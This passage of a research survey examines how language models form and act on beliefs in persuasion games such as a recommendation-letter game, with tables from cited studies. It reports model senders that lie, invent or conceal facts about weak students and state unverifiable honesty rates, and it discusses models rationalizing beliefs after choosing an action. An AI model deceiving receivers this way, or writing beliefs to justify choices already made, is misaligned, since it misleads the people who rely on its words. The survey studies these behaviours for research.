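This announcement contains much less than the theory assumes, because it leaves out how often the professor recommends weak students. Knowing that he uses a positive tone with a probability of 0.2, for example, does not help, since the model might recommend many or few weak students in that tone. A researcher could measure the rate for each style by having the professor write letters for several hundred weak students and counting the recommendations, then put it in the prompt.

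Free-text letters also carry information beyond the recommendation. In one example, the professor mentions that a weak student has a grade average of 2.1 and then praises her resilience. An employer who reads this should state a much lower posterior than for an average letter. To make the game comparable with the textbook version, Li and colleagues also ran a variant in which a model scored how strongly each letter supported the student and a program rounded the score to "recommend" or "don't recommend".

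The solver came close to the known solutions in this simplified variant. After about ten rounds of search, each player could gain only about 0.1 by changing strategy. The results for free-text letters were slightly worse. Li and colleagues presented a later version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. That version adds a form of the board game Diplomacy in which the players exchange messages.

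### What happens without the announcement

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one part of their method at a time. They used free-text messages in three games (letters, courtroom and police patrols) and averaged the results over 20 runs. Removing the obedience penalty substantially changed how often the sender lied, while removing the announced writing style had little effect on how often the sender lied or truthfully described strong students.

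They suggest that commitment may develop without an announcement. A sender who deals with a long series of receivers needs a reputation for credibility, so he may benefit from keeping to an unwritten rule. The search procedure makes this plausible because it repeatedly adjusts the employer's instructions in response to the professor's letters and the resulting payoffs, so the employer's strategy can adapt to the professor's rule even if her prompt never mentions it.

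The ablation gives little evidence about calibration either way. The rate of lying describes the sender's behavior, and it could stay the same even if the receiver's beliefs became much more accurate. The employer is prompted to guess the quality and make a decision but never to give a probability, so there is no stated posterior to score. The preprint and its appendices report no ECE and no measure of belief-action consistency, with or without the announcement, and the abstract of the ICML version makes no claim about either. No one seems to have directly measured how announcing the sender's rule affects a receiving model's calibration.

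Another experiment in the preprint comes closer, because it fixes the sender's rule and examines the receiver. The message revealed nothing about the state under one rule and everything under the other. The receiver learned the best strategy in all three games, but neither rule required it to weigh evidence. An employer can ignore the uninformative letters and, like the trusting employer, believe the honest ones. A rate of 0.4 or 0.8 would have tested whether the model could arrive at a belief in between.

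### Learning the rule from experience

In a repeated version of the game, Li and colleagues replace the announcement with a record of earlier rounds. The employer sees which students the professor recommended, whether she hired them and what she earned. Since a hire earns 1 or −1, the record also shows whether each student she hired was strong.

A record this short is a poor substitute for an announced rate. The game lasts five rounds, so by the last round the employer has seen only four earlier students. At a rate of 0.4, two or three of them would have had letters. The share of strong students among three letters has a standard error of about 0.29. She would need about 80 letters to reduce that error to 0.06, the difference between the true posterior of 5/9 and the break-even point of 1/2.

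The record changes how both sides behave. The professor began fairly honestly, found that lying worked to his advantage, and then lied less when the employer retaliated by ignoring his letters. Li and colleagues conclude that a commitment is effective only if the receiver accepts it, and they compare the game to bargaining.

But the employer may be retaliating without revising any belief. In this version, the search produces short programs that select the next instruction from the history. One program gives the employer a "strict" decision threshold after a run of rounds without a gain if her average reward is negative, and a "high" risk tolerance after a run of successes. These instructions could change whether she hires at a given belief. A researcher who scored her actions against the original payoffs of 1 and −1 might count a decision as inconsistent when the model was following its new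 instruction.

### Persuaders who describe their own honesty

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, object that a real listener rarely knows the speaker's rule when a conversation starts. They have the persuader explain the rule as part of its message. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80% chance that he is a liar. An honest seller describes a bad car truthfully and a dishonest one makes it sound good, so the signalling rule is that 80% of bad cars get a favourable description. If half of all cars are good, Bayes' rule puts the probability that a favourably described car is good at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 56%.

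The message also gives background, describes the car and explains why the buyer should accept. One version shows the calculation, and the other makes the same argument in everyday language. He et al. compared both with a naive message that appealed to the receiver's preferences and a stronger rhetorical message with devices such as emotional appeals. They tested eight persuading models against five receiving models on 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of offers that the receivers accepted when the persuader knew the priors and payoffs.

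| Persuader | Rule, with calculation | Rule, everyday language | Naive message | Strong rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Most persuaders did much better when they described their own honesty. The smallest Qwen model could not use the version with calculations until the researchers trained it on about 1,700 successful examples from DeepSeek. When both sides had to work out the priors and payoffs themselves, the everyday version still did best, with acceptance rates of 0.80 to 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.86 for the naive message. The version with calculations had little or no advantage for most persuaders in this setting.

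Explaining Bayesian persuasion in the receivers' instructions made them more sceptical of GPT-5's naive messages, but not of its messages with calculations, in which it stated a rule. Receivers given the explanation accepted 50% of the naive messages, compared with 75% for receivers without it. Both groups accepted 98% of the messages with calculations.

These acceptance rates measure how often the persuader succeeds, not how accurate the receiver's beliefs are. The method chooses the narrated probabilities so that accepting is at least as good as rejecting for a receiver who believes them. A receiver that reasoned perfectly would accept, but so would one that accepted everything, and He and colleagues suspect that the smaller models agree too readily. From further checks, they attribute the gains to Bayesian reasoning and not to the format of the message. Even so, an acceptance does not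 show whether the receiver put the probability at 56% or 95%. The same set-up could test calibration and consistency if it asked the receiver for that probability and included rules under which the receiver should refuse.

### Commitment among people

Laboratory experiments with people show that commitment can change how much information senders convey. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) studied cheap talk, Bayesian persuasion and the disclosure of verifiable information within a single framework. The theory predicts that commitment increases the information transmitted when the receiver cannot verify messages and reduces it when she can.

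The letter game shows why. With unverifiable letters and no commitment, the employer learns nothing, so any credible rule is an improvement. Suppose instead that the professor can attach an official transcript or leave it out, but cannot forge one. Without commitment, he attaches every strong student's transcript to get that student hired, and the employer infers that the others are weak. She learns everything and earns 1/3 per student. If the professor can commit, he does better by withholding the transcripts of all strong students and half of the weak ones. A missing transcript then leaves the employer with a posterior of 1/2 that the student is strong. If she hires at that point, two students in three get jobs and she earns nothing.

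Fréchette and colleagues found that their subjects responded to commitment in the direction the theory predicts under both conditions, though not all of them matched its quantitative predictions. It is reasonable to expect some response from language models too, since many of them learned from human writing. The result is also a reason not to assume that commitment always makes the receiver better informed. But it concerns how much information people transmit, so assessing a model's calibration still requires asking the model for a posterior and scoring it.

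### Does an announced rule bind the sender?

An announced rate of 0.4 helps the employer only if the professor keeps to it, as the theory requires. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, the style announced to the employer is also part of the professor's instructions, so it binds him to the extent that the model follows its prompt. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the persuader already knows the state when it describes its own honesty, and nothing forces the description to be true. A seller with a bad car can claim any rate that makes the buyer accept, so a cautious buyer should not rely on the claimed rate unless she has an independent reason to believe it.

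Even a sender who follows the announced rule can undermine it by applying it more than once. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run others and disclose only some of the results. If the sender would benefit from such selection and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments he can run, no equilibrium gives him the payoff he would get under full commitment.

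A language model makes this kind of selection easy, because it can write several letters and send only the most favourable. Suppose each attempt produces a recommendation for a weak student with probability 0.4, as announced, but the professor secretly allows himself a second attempt. The true rate becomes 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the posterior after a letter falls from 5/9 (about 0.56) to 0.44. An employer who trusts the announcement still states 5/9 and hires. Her ECE rises from 0 to 0.089 and she loses 0.093 per student, although her actions still follow from her stated beliefs.

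Checking each message is not enough to prevent this. Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, points out that a sender who sees the experiment's result before the receiver does can suppress unfavourable results, even if every result he discloses is verifiably correct. Azar asks when commitment can be implemented in practice, and uses as his benchmark persuasion in which the receiver obtains the signal privately.

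Persuasion does not always depend on commitment, however. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who cannot commit, gathers information in private and chooses which verifiable results to disclose. Under general conditions, this sender can do as well as one with full commitment, even though the receiver doesn't know how much the sender has withheld. Free-text letters are not verifiable in this way. In some of the letters that Li and colleagues collected, the professor invented or concealed facts about weak students, and the employer had no documents to check them against.

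A researcher who wants to study only the receiver can use a program to enforce the announced rule. The program recommends each weak student with probability 0.4, regardless of what the sending model would have chosen. Any difference between the stated posterior and 5/9 is then the receiver's error. To test how the receiver responds when the sender departs from the announced rule, the researcher can raise the true rate to 0.64 while the prompt still gives 0.4, and see whether a record of past hires leads the receiver to stop relying on the announcement.

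## Interventions within one model: writing the belief down before acting

A belief that a model writes down for itself adds no evidence, unlike an announced signalling rule, so any improvement in the model's action must come from better use of the evidence it already has.

### How a written belief could reach the action

A language model passes its text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. An estimate that forms in a middle layer can influence only the layers above it, for the current token and for later ones. Once the model writes the estimate down, the estimate enters the first layer as part of the text, and every layer can use it to produce the next tokens.

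Suppose a model in the employer's role must answer "hire" or "don't hire" immediately. It has to work out the posterior of 5/9 and compare it with the threshold of 1/2 before it writes anything. If it writes "5/9" first, it then only has to make the comparison. Writing the posterior down should therefore help most when the posterior takes several steps to compute, and help little when the model already reasons at length before it answers.

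The model may still ignore what it has written, or it may write down a wrong belief and follow it. If the professor recommends 80% of weak students, the posterior after a letter is 0.38. A model that writes "0.9" and hires has acted consistently with its stated belief, but it would have done better to decline without writing anything.

### Beliefs inside the model and beliefs in the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues compared the two kinds of belief in three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models played repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a three-player form of poker, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the hidden facts from the model's activity just before it acted, and asked the model in text about the same facts.

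The probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on up to 2,600 games with known answers, while the models got no such training. Still, the models' activity contained information that their statements left out.

To test whether this information affected the models' choices, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity in the direction that a probe associated with a different belief. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, this moved the choices towards those the model made when the different belief was true, compared with 50% by chance. For the smallest model in poker, the figure was close to chance.

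Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt, which changed the models' choices substantially. They conclude that the models are more sensitive to written beliefs than to internal ones, but the two experiments used different measures, so the size of the difference is unclear. Writing the beliefs down did not consistently increase the models' payoffs.

Inaccurate beliefs do not explain the missing gain. In the repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's own choices closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Choosing the best response to the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the rest. Across the three models, this best response beat the model's own play in about 95% of games, but that count includes gains of any size, so a model that chose the best action with 99% probability would still count as worse.

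The design of the games suggests that much of the difficulty lay in comparing payoffs. The researchers drew every payoff at random from the same range, so in half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on what the opponent does, while action A yields 4.2 or 4.4. The best action in that game is the same whatever the player believes about the opponent, so writing the belief down cannot improve on it. Games in which the best action depends on the belief would better test whether writing it down helps.

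The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, so even when it stated the belief, a model had to calculate and compare the expected payoffs without writing out any steps. Models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when its label was "A", but a much lower one when it was "B". When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the preference still followed the letter. Writing the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably improve overall payoffs.

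Models can also choose well when probes detect little of the relevant belief. In one version of the repeated games, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers varied how hard it was to tell which. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the condition where the probes identified the type least accurately. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions and the payoffs. If so, writing the belief down would add a step that the decision did not need.

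These results limit the claim about written beliefs but don't settle it. The text came from a probe, so the models were reading an estimate they hadn't written themselves. A model that works out its own belief in writing might use it differently. Newer models may also do better. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions, but it returned in games with three.

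### Agent-BRACE: one model for beliefs and another for actions

Developers can also build an agent that must act on what it has written. In *ABBEL*, after each observation, the agent updates a written summary of what it knows, then chooses its action using only that summary. *Agent-BRACE* adds a degree of certainty to each statement. Its belief model and its policy, the model that chooses actions, start as copies of the same small language model and are trained together.

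At each step, the belief model reads the goal, its previous belief and the latest observation, and updates its list of claims. The seven labels are confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful and unknown. The belief model's prompt forbids plans and recommendations. The policy sees only the list, the goal and the latest observation.

Reinforcement learning rewards the policy only for completing the task. The belief model's reward also depends on whether its claims are correct, whether it takes in new observations, and whether it uses the full range of labels. A larger language model judges the first two by comparing the claims with the game.

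The researchers trained the agents on quests in a text-based game and tested them on harder quests, treasure hunts and cooking tasks. The table shows the average success rate on the three kinds of task for agents built from two small models.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to act from the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with two labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
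| Agent-BRACE with a frozen belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Frozen model writing plain summaries | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Agent-BRACE had the best average for both models, although the Qwen3 version did worse on cooking than the agent with the full history (69.0% against 75.5%). Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered success, which suggests that the policy used the finer distinctions.

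When the researchers froze the belief model and trained only the policy, the agent did worse than one that wrote no beliefs and acted from the full history. A written belief that replaces the history can lose information the policy needs, and the belief model apparently had to learn what to keep.

Part of Agent-BRACE's advantage may also come from its shorter input. Training games lasted at most 15 turns, while test games could last 100. The agent with the full history therefore had to handle much longer texts than in training, while Agent-BRACE's list of claims stayed about the same length. Giving the policy both the list and the history would be a fairer test of the written belief.

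The beliefs became more accurate during a game. Their Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by the fourteenth step. This is still worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by giving every claim a probability of 50%, although the paper describes it as better. The score is poor partly because "unknown" is treated as a probability of 0. Early on, 68% of the claims with this label were true. If "unknown" counted as 50%, the average squared error on these claims would be 0.25 instead of 0.68. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time.

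More accurate beliefs did not always bring more success. Without the rewards for correct and up-to-date claims, success on quests fell from 88% to 72%, but success on cooking rose from 69% to 82%. The belief model still got a reward when the policy succeeded, so it could learn to write beliefs that helped the policy even if they were poorly calibrated.

*Agent-BRACE* reports success rates, step counts and belief scores, but these don't show whether each action was the best response to the written belief. A best response would be hard to calculate in these games, because the value of an action such as opening a door depends on everything the agent does afterwards. The policy must rely on the written belief for anything it saw earlier, but it could still use that belief badly or respond mainly to the latest observation.

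### The belief-action gap before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues score actions against beliefs in a simple maze where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Their measure, the belief-action gap R, is the payoff lost under the belief, as in the choice experiments. However, they get the belief from probes, and they define an action's payoff as the value of the state it leads to, which they infer from the model's own choices.

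They calculated R for 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model. For each decision, they compared an action they forced the model to take immediately with the one it took after reasoning. With reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. On states not used to train the probes, it fell from 0.316 to 0.199.

The decoded beliefs about the agent's position were less certain after reasoning. Their entropy, which is zero for a certain belief and rises as the probability spreads over more states, increased from 1.494 to 2.085. The probes' single best guess of the agent's location was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

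Okcu and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the most likely explanation is that the probes read different parts of the text. Before reasoning, they used the last three tokens of the prompt, which had just described the maze. After reasoning, they used the last three tokens before the action, when the model's activity may have reflected the coming move more than the agent's location. The prompt showed the whole maze throughout, so the rise in entropy doesn't mean that the model became less certain of the agent's location.

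The less sharp beliefs may account for part of the fall in R. In the letter game, turning away a student loses 0.80 at a belief of 0.9 but only 0.11 at a belief of 5/9. The same action therefore looks more consistent under a less sharp belief, even if the model has not changed how it decides.

The inferred values, fitted separately before and after reasoning, predicted 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, where a random guess among the four moves would get 25%. Because the first figure is so close to chance, the values used to calculate the earlier gap may be a poor measure of what the model preferred. The result gives some support to the idea that text helps a model act consistently, but the model wrote plans and calculations as well as beliefs, so it doesn't show that stating a belief in particular helps.

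### Does the statement come after the choice?

A written belief can agree with an action because the model has already chosen the action and writes a belief to fit. An employer model might decide to hire, write "0.7" to justify the decision, and then hire. Its belief-action consistency would be perfect, but the stated belief would not have influenced the decision.

The timing of choices makes this plausible. In the 1,276 decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, the median action commitment (the point after which the preferred action no longer changes) came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, with a median lead of 523 tokens. A belief stated near the end of such reasoning would usually come after the choice.

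Changes in the preferred action also rarely coincided with changes in the accuracy of the reported facts. The researchers asked the model six questions about the current state of the maze at successive points in its reasoning. The preferred action changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases did at least one answer go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it. But a maze in plain view is a poor test of whether beliefs influence actions, because the model can read the facts directly and the difficulty is in planning a route.

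Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the same kind of timing for yes-or-no answers. They had Qwen3-4B solve small arithmetic problems in a fixed format that put the answer last. At each token, they calculated the probability the model gave each answer. They counted the model as committed from the first point where its eventual answer had at least 88% of the two answers' combined probability and then remained the more probable one until it appeared in the text.

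On average, the model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before stating it, in responses that took 37 to 54 tokens to reach the answer. The preference predicted the model's answer, whether or not that answer was true. In eight cases, the model settled early on a wrong answer.

A model can commit to an answer early because it has already worked the answer out, just as a person who has added up the numbers knows the result before writing it. This could explain what happened when the model had to say whether a sum was even, where its preference settled roughly 60% of the way to the answer. The explanation is less plausible when the model had to say which of two sums was larger, because its preference settled after only about five tokens, probably before it had written out the sums. Even so, Zhang and colleagues caution that an early preference does not prove that the later text is a rationalization.

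Researchers can identify the point of commitment only in retrospect, because it marks the last change that happened. Other text might have caused a further change. Okcu and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning which stated that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when the probability of its eventual action was below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

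Later text can therefore still change a choice that seems settled, which counts against the strongest form of the objection. But the inserted sentence was an instruction. Changing a stated belief might have less effect, because the model would have to work out what the new belief implied.

### Changing the order and editing the belief

Researchers could use two controls to distinguish a belief that guides the action from one that follows it. They can vary whether the model states its belief or its action first, and they can edit the written belief while leaving the evidence unchanged.

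In the letter game, she would ask some copies of the model for a belief and then an action, others for an action and then a belief, and a third group for an action alone. If writing the belief helps, the first group should choose better than the third. Agreement between belief and action is less informative, because it could be just as high when the action comes first. Even a belief written first may be a rationalization, since the model may settle on an action before it writes anything.

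The researcher can deal with this problem by editing the model's stated belief. For example, after the model reads the letter and writes "0.56", she replaces the number and lets the model continue to its decision. She should also vary the penalty for a weak hire, because a model might treat any high number as a hint to hire. The table shows what a model would do if it used the number as a belief.

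| Number left in the text | Weak hire loses 1 | Weak hire loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Decline | Decline |
| 0.6 | Hire | Decline |
| 0.8 | Hire | Hire |

A model that took the number only as a hint would probably treat 0.6 the same way under both penalties. For comparison, the researcher should also change a number irrelevant to the decision, such as the date of the letter.

When the model gives its action before its belief, she can test for rationalization by editing the action. The model's decision is not evidence about the student, so the edit should not change the stated posterior. If she changes "hire" to "don't hire" and the stated posterior falls from 0.56 to 0.4, the model has fitted its belief to the choice.

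If the evidence is still in the prompt, an action that doesn't follow the edited number would be hard to interpret. The model may detect that "0.3" is wrong, recalculate 5/9 and hire, which would be good reasoning and wouldn't show that its beliefs have no effect on its actions. The researcher could repeat the test with the evidence removed after the model has stated its belief, so that the model has only the number to use.

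Several studies use part of this design. Sobotka and colleagues put beliefs in the prompt and kept the game the same, but they used the probe's estimate instead of changing the model's own statement. Okcu and colleagues edited the reasoning itself, but their added sentences recommended actions. Aggarwal's triage instruction had models record a verdict before acting, but it also told them what to consider. In the card-game study by Kingston and colleagues, the model always chose its move before stating a belief, which leaves the opposite order untested.

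*Agent-BRACE* comes closest in its structure. The belief model writes before the policy acts and is not allowed to include a plan, so the text cannot simply justify a move the policy has already chosen. The policy has no other record of earlier observations, so the effect of editing the text is easy to interpret. For example, a researcher could change "probable" to "doubtful" on the claim that the key is in a distant room, and count how often the policy still looks there.
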